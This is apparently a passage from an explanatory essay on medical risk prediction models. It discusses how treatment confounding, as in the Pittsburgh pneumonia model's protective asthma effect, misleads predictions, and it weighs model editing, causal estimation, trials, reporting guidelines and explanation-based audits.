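Caruana and colleagues warn that if a developer removes a feature and retrains the model, the curves for correlated features will change. One of those curves can then include the effect of the care that asthmatics receive.

Suppose, as in the earlier SHAP example, that 70% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients wheeze, and that wheezing affects neither treatment nor survival. A model retrained with wheezing in place of asthma predicts a 10.2% risk for patients who wheeze and 11.3% for those who don't. It therefore still predicts a below-average risk for most asthmatics, even though asthma is no longer an input.

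A closer substitute for asthma restores almost the whole effect. If 95% of asthmatics and 1% of other patients had a prescription for an inhaler, a model using prescriptions would predict a risk of 8.8% for those who had one, close to the original 8.6%. Electronic records often contain several such substitutes.

If the developer sets the asthma term to zero without retraining, the other features keep any share of the effect they already had but do not take on more. In the earlier example, where the model spread the effect over asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease, a patient with all three would still get 0.21 of the 0.31 reduction. A GA2M may also contain pairwise terms that include asthma, which the developer would have to edit separately.

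Retraining without asthmatics largely avoids this because it removes most of the records of how well they fared, though some asthmatics would stay in the data if their charts did not mention asthma. Applying the retrained model to asthmatics also means assuming that they fare like other patients with the same findings, which the doctors doubted.

### The objection that editing is a patch

Lasko and colleagues argue that the pneumonia model does not estimate what its users want to know. They also criticise the 2015 paper for patching the weights on asthma and other counterintuitive terms instead of pointing out that the project's assumption had failed.

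This is a little unfair to Caruana and colleagues, who wrote that asthmatics were at much higher risk if not hospitalized and wanted further investigation before editing the terms for chronic lung disease or chest pain. But the objection has merit, because the mismatch affects every prediction and an editor changes only the terms that look wrong. When half of the invented hospital's asthmatics go to intensive care, as in the earlier case, asthma raises the model's predicted risk, so a reviewer would have no obvious reason to edit its term. The predicted risk for asthmatics is still 6 points below their risk under standard care.

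One argument for editing the model is that the data needed to predict risk under a chosen treatment may not exist. Caruana and colleagues argue that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data, so developers have to learn from the data they have. No analysis of the Pittsburgh inpatients alone could have estimated an asthmatic's risk if treated at home. If a hospital will use the model anyway, setting the asthma term to zero is safer for asthmatics than leaving it negative.

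The edit might still be wrong and keep some asthmatics in hospital unnecessarily, if they did better because they arrived with milder pneumonia. That is probably a smaller harm than sending home someone who needs intensive care, but Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, especially for patients with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home.

A hospital could also choose not to use the model for asthmatics, or for any admission decisions. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues suggest limiting ordinary prediction models to purposes such as planning care and offering psychological support. If the model is already in use, a cautious edit is defensible as a stopgap. But doctors should not read the edited figure of 11% as an estimate of an asthmatic's risk without intensive care.

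### Estimating risk under a named treatment

A model can estimate an asthmatic's risk under standard care by learning from asthmatics who received standard care. But doctors may have given those patients standard care because they were less ill. Standardisation corrects for recorded differences between these patients and other asthmatics.

Let L stand for facts that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but are not among the predictors X that a doctor will enter. The formula is

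P(Yᵃ = 1 | X) = Σₗ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X, L = l) · P(L = l | X)

where the sum runs over every possible value of L. The researcher first estimates the risk for each value of L among patients who received treatment a. The researcher then averages those risks, weighting each by how common that value is among all patients with the same X, whatever treatment they received. If X already includes everything relevant, L is unnecessary and the formula becomes P(Y = 1 | A = a, X).

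Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 asthmatics in the invented hospital are severely ill. Under standard care, 40% of the severely ill asthmatics and 15% of the others would die. Doctors give standard care to only 5 of the severely ill and 45 of the others. The expected death rate among these 50 patients is 17.5%, because few of them are severely ill. Standardisation gives the correct risk for all asthmatics:

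0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

#### What has to be true

The records must include every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors kept some asthmatics out of intensive care because they looked well, and nobody recorded that, the estimated risk without intensive care will be too low. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues point out that developers usually choose predictors for accuracy, and that predictors chosen this way will not generally remove confounding. Adding every available variable doesn't solve the problem, because variables affected by the treatment, such as blood oxygen measured after intensive care has begun, can distort the estimate.

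How patients enter the data also matters. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts both people who rarely exercise and people who think they are infected. Among its users, exercise would appear to raise the risk of infection, and a model trained on their data could wrongly advise people to exercise less.

The data must also include patients of every relevant kind who received each treatment, a condition called positivity. Some people have suggested using EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, to decide whether to operate, but its training data don't meet this condition because every patient had the operation. The Pittsburgh data don't meet it for decisions about home treatment because they include only inpatients.

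Finally, the treatment must be well defined. "Intensive care" could mean a ventilator for one patient and closer monitoring for another. Risk "at home" depends on whether the patient gets antibiotics and how soon someone checks on them. If the records mix several versions of a treatment, the estimate describes the mixture, which may differ from what the next patient would receive.

Treatment that begins after the prediction can also bias estimates of untreated risk. If a developer excludes everyone who later started treatment, the estimated risk of death will be too high, because the excluded patients all survived long enough to start it. Avoiding this error, called immortal time bias, requires records of when each patient started and stopped treatment, and often of how their condition changed in between.

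### Too few untreated patients

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate may be too uncertain to use. In the invented hospital, only 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics receive standard care. If 10 of them die, the estimated risk is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. That interval includes 12%, the risk for other patients under standard care, so the data would be consistent with asthma adding no risk.

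The estimate of risk under usual care is less useful but much more precise, because it uses all 1,000 asthmatics. With 86 deaths among them, its interval runs from about 7% to 10.5%.

Adjusting for severity makes the shortage of patients worse. If 2 of the 5 severely ill asthmatics on standard care die, the 95% confidence interval for that group's risk of death runs from about 12% to 77%. A statistical model can narrow the interval by assuming that severity has the same effect in asthmatics as in everyone else, but five patients are too few to test that assumption well.

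To estimate the 20% risk to within about 5 percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 250 asthmatics on standard care. If 5% of asthmatics receive standard care, that means records of about 5,000 asthmatics. When doctors give intensive care to a larger share of asthmatics, fewer patients are left from whom to estimate the risk without it.

### Borrowing treatment effects from trials

Modellers can get around the shortage by taking a treatment's effect from published trials and building it into the model. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* develops this idea for heart attacks and strokes, using British primary-care records of 2 million men and 2 million women.

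The simplest version, the treatment offset model, fixes the weight on a drug at the value that outside evidence supports and estimates the other weights from the records as usual. The paper illustrates this with Jane, a fictional 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk at 17.7% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% without them, the same misleading pattern as in PREDICT. The treatment offset model gives 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

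When Jane returns three months later, the drugs have lowered her blood pressure to 120, and the treatment offset model now puts her risk at 11.1% if she keeps taking them. This estimate is too low because it counts the drugs' benefit twice, once through the weight on treatment and again through her lower blood pressure.

The paper's unexposed mediator model avoids this by continuing to use Jane's blood pressure from before treatment. It works well for one or two drugs but becomes unwieldy when several treatments affect several measurements. The modifiable risk factor model instead represents each treatment by its effects on blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, so it can estimate the benefit of a diet even though few medical records show who followed one.

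Fixing so many weights made the predictions less accurate. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the other models. A two-component model restored accuracy by making an ordinary prediction at the first visit and using outside evidence only for changes after that. Doctors have to keep the measurements from the first visit for as long as they use this model.

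| Model | Jane's risk without blood-pressure drugs | Jane's risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Treatment offset, first visit | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| Treatment offset, three months later | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Unexposed mediator, either visit | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Modifiable risk factor | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Two-component | 16.9% | 10.7% |

The last two rows assume that the drugs lower her blood pressure to 120. All the causal models predict that treatment would reduce Jane's risk, but their estimates of that risk differ by up to 2 points. The two-component model also estimates her risk at 12.6% with a statin and 6.2% if she brings her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol to healthy levels.

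The same approach could help with asthma if the records showed who received intensive care. Suppose a trial among the invented hospital's patients without asthma found that intensive care multiplied the odds of death by 0.47. A developer could divide the treated asthmatics' odds of death by 0.47 to estimate their risk under standard care. The estimate would be 15.7%, much closer to the true 20% than the 11.1% obtained by setting the asthma term to zero. It would still be too low because, in this example, intensive care helps asthmatics more than other patients.

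Trial results can also mislead even when the treatment effect is the same for everyone. The model needs the odds ratio among patients with the same predictors, but trials often report the odds ratio for the whole group. The two can differ even without confounding because of how odds ratios average. The paper acknowledges that many of its inputs are open to this bias and that it ignores their uncertainty.

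### Checking predictions about care that patients did not receive

An ordinary test set can't show whether a model correctly predicts risk under a chosen treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes ordinary measures of accuracy from counterfactual validation, which tests predictions about care that patients might have received. It also discusses overlap diagnostics, which check whether the data contain enough comparable patients under each treatment.

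For its main test, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* calculated the outcomes patients would have had under a different treatment, using the same drug effects it had built into the models. Good results in such a test show that the rest of the model works if those effects are correct, but they are not evidence for the effects themselves. Varying the assumed effects made little difference across the whole population, partly because fewer than one person in ten was taking either type of drug at the start.

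A more independent test uses data from patients only for as long as they stick to the treatment strategy being tested, and gives extra weight to those who resemble the patients excluded for departing from it. In the invented hospital, each of the 5 severely ill asthmatics on standard care would represent 40 patients. One more death among the five would therefore raise the estimated risk for all 1,000 asthmatics by 4 percentage points.

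When the researchers applied this test to the two-component model, its predictions looked wrong in the same direction for both men and women. But the test gave a few patients so much weight that it relied on a small fraction of the sample. When the researchers used the same method to estimate the drugs' effects, some came out reversed, which suggests that the method had not removed the confounding. The failure could therefore lie in the model, the test or both. The researchers could not independently confirm their predictions, even with 4 million records and some of the best-studied drugs in medicine.

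### What trials can add

Randomly assigning treatment removes the confounding. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues describe randomised trials as the only data source from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate risk under each treatment. A developer can fit a model to the trial patients assigned to standard care and interpret its predictions as risks under standard care.

Suppose a trial assigned 3,000 of the invented hospital's patients to intensive or standard care, and 10% had asthma. About 150 asthmatics would receive standard care, and if 30 died, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 27%. That interval would be narrower than the one from the hospital's records of 1,000 asthmatics and would exclude the 12% risk for other patients on standard care.

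Such a trial would be hard to justify if doctors were confident that asthmatics needed intensive care. Trials also tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients a model will later be used for. The largest dialysis trial, for example, excluded patients who needed dialysis urgently.

A trial can also test the model itself. The Pittsburgh group proposed randomising clinicians, and Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues recommend randomising whole hospitals. Data from old trials may allow a cheaper first check, if there is enough detail to work out how patients would have fared under the model's advice.

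### What the guidelines ask about treatment

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline on what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) asks them to describe the decision the model is meant to support, such as hospital admission or starting a treatment. It also asks for details of treatments patients received before the prediction, and of any later treatments that could have affected the outcome.

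A pneumonia study that followed this advice would have to report that some patients went to intensive care, which could lead readers to suspect the asthma problem. But the item on treatment applies only "if relevant", and developers who have not thought about treatment effects may decide that it isn't. Neither item covers whether the predicted risk is the risk under usual care or without treatment.

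PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models and the studies that test them. Its 34 questions cover the data, predictors, outcomes and analysis, but none mentions treatment. Separate ratings cover whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

An assessor who used PROBAST+AI on the Pittsburgh model might notice that it was meant for decisions about home treatment but was trained only on inpatients. The flaw in the invented hospital's model would be harder to notice. Its patients could be representative, its sample large and its calibration perfect, so it could do well on all the questions and still underestimate an asthmatic's risk under standard care by more than half. The assessor would have to realise that "death under usual care" is the wrong outcome for deciding who gets intensive care.

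Moons and colleagues expect regulators, hospitals and journal editors to use the tool, so a question about treatment could reach many of the people who decide whether a model is used. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues want both TRIPOD and PROBAST to require a precise statement of the risk being predicted, including the role of treatment. For the Pittsburgh project, that statement might have been "the risk of death within 60 days if this patient is treated at home". A reader could then have seen that data on inpatients alone could not support this estimate.

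## Whether reading explanations is enough to audit a model

The asthma story suggests a simple way to audit a model, meaning to check that it is safe for a particular use. A hospital could show the model's explanations to people who know medicine and ask them to look for anything strange. The argument for this kind of audit has four steps:

1. If a model has learned a dangerous pattern, the pattern appears in its explanation.
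2. A competent reviewer who sees the pattern finds it surprising.
3. The reviewer works out what caused the pattern.
4. A model that surprises no reviewer is therefore safe to use.

Caruana and colleagues present their models as a way to look into the data and find questions for further investigation, and they want developers to validate models before anyone uses them on patients. A hospital that approves a model because its clinicians saw nothing odd in the explanations is relying on a stronger claim, close to the view that reading explanations is enough to audit a model.

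The conclusion depends mostly on the first two steps. If every dangerous pattern were visible, and every visible one surprised somebody, then a model that surprised nobody would have no dangerous patterns. The cause of a pattern matters later, when a reviewer has found it and has to choose the right repair.

### Explanations that do not match the model

Many hospital models are black boxes, too complicated for anyone to read. Developers often explain them with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the black box if the simple model matched it perfectly.

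An explanation that is right for most patients can still miss the asthma problem. If 8% of patients have asthma, a simple model used to explain a black box could match its predictions for the other 92% but be wrong about its predictions for every patient with asthma.

Even when an explanation model closely matches the original, the two may use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. Similarly, an explanation of a pneumonia model could attribute to asthma an effect that the model had attached to wheezing.

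Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding", because users end up believing they understand the black box better than they do. They also pointed out that two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations.

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly, so that the explanation is the calculation itself. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. The pneumonia results support her, since the GA2M slightly outperformed both of the unreadable methods that Caruana and colleagues tried. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy for images and genetic data, but they accept that complex models may have little advantage when predictions rest on relatively few facts from patients' records,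 so they and Rudin largely agree about models like the Pittsburgh one.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to critics of after-the-fact explanations that every technology can fail, and that users can learn to allow for its failures. They too recommend a simple, readable model wherever possible. Rudin's argument is aimed at explanations that approximate a model, but not all explanations do. One version of SHAP, described earlier, exactly recovers the terms of an additive model that has no pairwise terms.

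Reviewers can miss a dangerous pattern even in a readable model if the pattern is spread over several related findings or appears among thousands of terms. The first step of the argument is therefore strongest when the model is small and reviewers read all of it, checking related findings together.

### A dangerous pattern that surprises nobody

In the invented hospital, doctors sent 95% of asthmatics to intensive care and asthma looked protective. Suppose they had sent 60% instead, with everything else unchanged. Observed mortality among asthmatics would be

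0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 8% = 12.8%

compared with 11.4% among other patients. The odds ratio for asthma would be about 1.14, whereas under standard care for everyone it would be 1.83. The model would rate asthma as mildly harmful. Doctors expect asthma to be harmful, so nobody would object.

The table gives results for other rates of intensive care. The last column shows how many more asthmatics out of 1,000 would die if the hospital gave them all standard care.

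| Share of asthmatics in intensive care | Their observed mortality | Odds ratio for asthma | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.8% | 1.80 | 12 |
| 30% | 16.4% | 1.52 | 36 |
| 60% | 12.8% | 1.14 | 72 |
| 80% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 96 |
| 95% | 8.6% | 0.73 | 114 |

The potential harm grows steadily with the share of asthmatics in intensive care, but the odds ratio falls below 1 only when that share passes about 72%. At that share, withdrawing intensive care from asthmatics would cause 86 more deaths per 1,000. A reviewer who looks for effects in the wrong direction would find nothing wrong at lower shares.

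If a model understates a patient's risk, a hospital may also give an intensive-care bed to the wrong patient. For example, a patient without asthma might have some other finding, perhaps older age, that multiplies the odds of death by 1.35 under either kind of care. The model predicts a 14.8% risk for this patient and 12.8% for an asthmatic without the finding, so the patient without asthma appears to need the bed more. Under standard care, however, the asthmatic's risk would be 20% and the other patient's 15.5%. Intensive care would lower the asthmatic's risk by 12 percentage points and the other patient's by fewer than 8.

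A reviewer might never see the asthma term. With 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other patients, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.39. Because that interval includes 1, a developer who kept only statistically significant predictors would drop asthma from the model.

If the term did survive, the explanation could make matters worse. The explanation for an asthmatic patient would show asthma adding about 0.12 to the log odds, which is correct for this model and matches the doctor's beliefs. One criticism that Cinà and colleagues discuss is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept explanations that fit one's existing beliefs. Here it would lead the doctor to trust a prediction 7 points below the risk under standard care.

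#### Real models with unsurprising errors

QRISK3, the British heart-risk model described earlier, can underestimate a patient's risk without statins even if every risk factor changes the prediction in the right direction. A reviewer could find every term medically sensible and still miss the problem.

van Geloven and colleagues give another example, in which the likely source of error is who joined the study. Researchers used UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 volunteers, to predict head and neck cancer. Several unhealthy habits were associated with higher risk, as anyone would expect, and the researchers suggested that dentists use the predictions to encourage healthier living. But only 5.5% of the people invited to join UK Biobank did so. If better-off people and people with particular biological risks were both more likely to volunteer, some of the association between habits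 and cancer could come from that selection. The habits may well cause cancer, but the model could still misstate how much a patient would gain by changing them.

Surprise is more useful for detecting other kinds of error. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study of models that diagnosed covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. People without medical training can see that these are not signs of disease. A small harmful effect of asthma is less likely to surprise anyone because it looks medically plausible.

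#### Could a reviewer notice that the effect is too small?

A lung specialist who believed that asthma nearly doubles the odds of death might question an odds ratio of 1.14. This is the best argument that competent reviewers will be surprised by such a figure, and it would apply to conditions whose untreated danger is well known.

For most conditions, though, a reviewer has no figure for untreated patients to compare with. Published studies of pneumonia in asthmatics describe patients who received treatment, so they may understate the danger for the same reason as the model. Terraneo and colleagues, in the largest such study described earlier, found about the same mortality with and without asthma. A reviewer who checked the model against that study would conclude that 1.14 was about right, or even a little high.

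Grote adds that medical knowledge is incomplete, which makes it hard to judge whether a relationship between two variables is real. He also cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in quite simple, readable models because they had too much information to take in.

### Surprising patterns with several possible causes

The age curve in the pneumonia model shows how predicted risk changes with age, but not why. Predicted risk jumps slightly at about 67, where the error bars are fairly narrow. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity, their health insurance and how soon they sought care. The curve falls above age 100. They suspect the model overfitted to a few very old patients, but also mention that people who live that long may have protective genes.

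They then list the general explanations for details of this kind: overfitting, correlation or interaction with other variables, an unmeasured variable, or a real effect. Any of these could produce the same curve.

The Table 2 fallacy is statisticians' name for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as the effect of that variable. The name comes from the table in which medical papers often list such coefficients. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that explanations of machine-learning models, such as rankings of important variables, invite the same misreading. Babic and colleagues similarly worry that users will build misleading stories from explanations. They point to medicine's long record of treatments that doctors believed in until studies showed they did not work.

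A reviewer does not need to know the cause of a pattern to stop a hospital from using the model. This reply supports a weaker version of the third step, in which the reviewer recognises that a pattern needs investigating and someone else finds its cause.

Rudin describes working this way on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair notes and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, going back to the data and trying again, which corrected errors and exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Her account gives no figures for the improvement, but it shows why reading a model can be valuable even when the model does not contain the reasons for its patterns.

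### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Some critics, including the philosopher Alex John London in 2019, conclude that hospitals should rely on testing models rather than explaining them. In Grote's summary, London argues that both medicine and machine learning produce powerful tools before anyone understands why they work, and that causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading. London therefore wants models to meet the same standard as other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials.

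Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also preferred validation to explanation. According to Cinà and colleagues, they accepted that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not its prediction for one patient, because users cannot tell whether such an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem for images, where a highlighted patch could mean many things, whereas an entry in a medical record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning that a doctor can check against other evidence.

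A doctor treating a patient with asthma could see from an explanation of that patient's prediction that asthma had lowered the predicted risk, and reject the prediction. A display of the model's overall behaviour is more dependable because it shows the asthma effect whether or not the next patient has asthma. Neither helps when treatment has distorted a risk factor's effect without reversing its sign.

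"Validation" can mean two different things in this debate. Ordinary validation tests a model on patients the developer set aside, so it misses treatment-confounded risk factors for the reasons given earlier, whether their effect is reversed or only understated. If the critics of explanation meant only this, a hospital that followed their advice would be no safer from the asthma problem.

According to Grote, London insists that evaluators measure patient outcomes as well as predictive accuracy. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. In 2021 they noted that manufacturers had brought most medical AI devices in the United States to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a trial.

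#### What a trial would detect

A trial can show that using a model harms patients, but it could easily miss an understated risk. Suppose that 10% of the invented hospital's patients have asthma and that 60% of them normally receive intensive care. Doctors who use the model give all asthmatics standard care and treat everyone else as before. Overall mortality then rises from about 11.5% to 12.3%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if it randomised whole hospitals.

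If the researchers had planned to compare the asthmatics separately, they would have needed about 410 asthmatics among roughly 4,100 patients in each group. The trial would be about an eighth of the size, but they could plan it this way only if they already suspected that asthma mattered.

This supports the view of Cinà and colleagues that there is no need to choose between explanation and evaluation. They argue that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial and decide which variables to balance between the trial's groups. A natural third use would be to list conditions to analyse separately. But Cinà and colleagues are clear that an explanation is not evidence about a treatment's effect unless the underlying model is causal.

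Grote's main objection to London is that a trial of a model reveals less about other hospitals than a trial of a drug does. He mentions a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting there. Treatment policies also vary between hospitals. A model could pass a trial at a hospital where doctors send asthmatics to intensive care regardless of its prediction, then cause deaths at another where doctors follow it.

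Grote defends readable models partly because they make it easier to spot features that may not carry over to another hospital. But he considers transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. In the September 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez similarly observe that an explanation may be persuasive yet provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

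### Safe for which decision?

Even if reviewers could spot every dangerous pattern, they could not declare a model safe without knowing how a hospital would use it. The original asthma term is accurate for an insurer but dangerous when a doctor uses it to choose whom to send home, and its graph is the same in both cases.

Van Geloven and colleagues therefore want developers to first name the treatment decision a model will support, then predict the patient's risk under each option. The idea dates back to at least 1987, the year the first of the Pittsburgh project's patients left hospital. Van Geloven and colleagues quote a warning from a paper published that year that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

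Van Geloven and colleagues report that medical guidelines recommend using prediction models to make decisions but don't explain how. For example, under the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria, a model that guides cancer treatment may include treatments as predictors or leave them out.

Even when a model is readable, its developers still need to specify the decision it will inform. Babic and colleagues, though sceptical of explanations for black boxes, recommend readable models for dividing scarce resources fairly. Their example is a system that allocates a limited number of dialysis machines by predicting the extent of patients' kidney damage. If the developers instead trained the system to predict death, using records of patients who had already had access to dialysis, it could rate patients with very high creatinine as being at fairly low risk. Even if everyone could read the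 rule and agreed that it applied equally to all, following it would deny dialysis to people whom dialysis had been keeping alive.

Reading a model can still help answer the question about decisions, because it shows what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the pneumonia model's 46 inputs can see that none is a treatment. This is more useful than any single curve, because it applies to every prediction.

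### Whether the Pittsburgh project needed a readable model

Caruana and colleagues present the asthma case as evidence that readable models are necessary in medicine, but a reviewer could have found the underlying flaw without seeing any model. The team discovered the problem by reading a rule and rejected the neural network because nobody could read it.

The project aimed to identify patients for whom outpatient treatment was "appropriate and safe", in the words of Ambrosino and colleagues. All the patients in the data had been in hospital. Those two facts are enough to show that the project was using outcomes in hospital to predict outcomes at home. The researchers had seen this and stated the necessary assumption in print, as van Geloven and colleagues and Lasko and colleagues both point out.

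A review of the study's design does not depend on a surprising finding, which is an important advantage over a review of explanations. Reviewers would have the same concern whether hospitals had sent 95%, 60% or 10% of asthmatics to intensive care. The review also applies equally to a neural network and a list of rules, and can take place before anyone trains either.

Its weakness is that it does not identify the patients in danger. A reviewer would have learned that the predictions might be wrong for home treatment, but not that asthmatics were a particular worry, or by how much the model underestimated their risk. Such a general warning is also easy to set aside, and the Pittsburgh researchers, who knew about their assumption, kept it for practical reasons. By Caruana's account, the asthma rule, in contrast, helped change their choice of model. Lasko and colleagues think the real error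 was asking the model the wrong question, but they still credit the readable model with bringing the problem to light.

The effect of the asthma rule is also easy to overstate. The project's 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, named a neural network as the best predictor and relied on a stronger form of the same assumption.

Finding the asthma pattern also did not require a special kind of model. The rule's only condition was asthma, so a table comparing death rates with and without asthma would have shown the same pattern. The researchers could have made such tables for every yes-or-no finding and shown them to the project's doctors. Logistic regression, already the standard method, also gave asthma a negative weight. Simple tables cannot show how a neural network combines several findings, and Caruana and colleagues' case for readable models is stronger there. They rejected the network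 because of errors they had not found, and tables of one finding at a time would not have ruled those out.

When the records include treatment, a reviewer can identify the patients at risk in a design review by comparing how often doctors gave the treatment to patients with and without each condition. In the invented hospital where asthma looks mildly harmful, 60% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients received intensive care. A reviewer would notice that difference immediately, even though the odds ratio of 1.14 would not stand out. The difference would be a reason to investigate asthma further, though it would not prove that intensive care had saved the asthmatics. This comparison would not have been possible with the Pittsburgh data, which do not record treatment.
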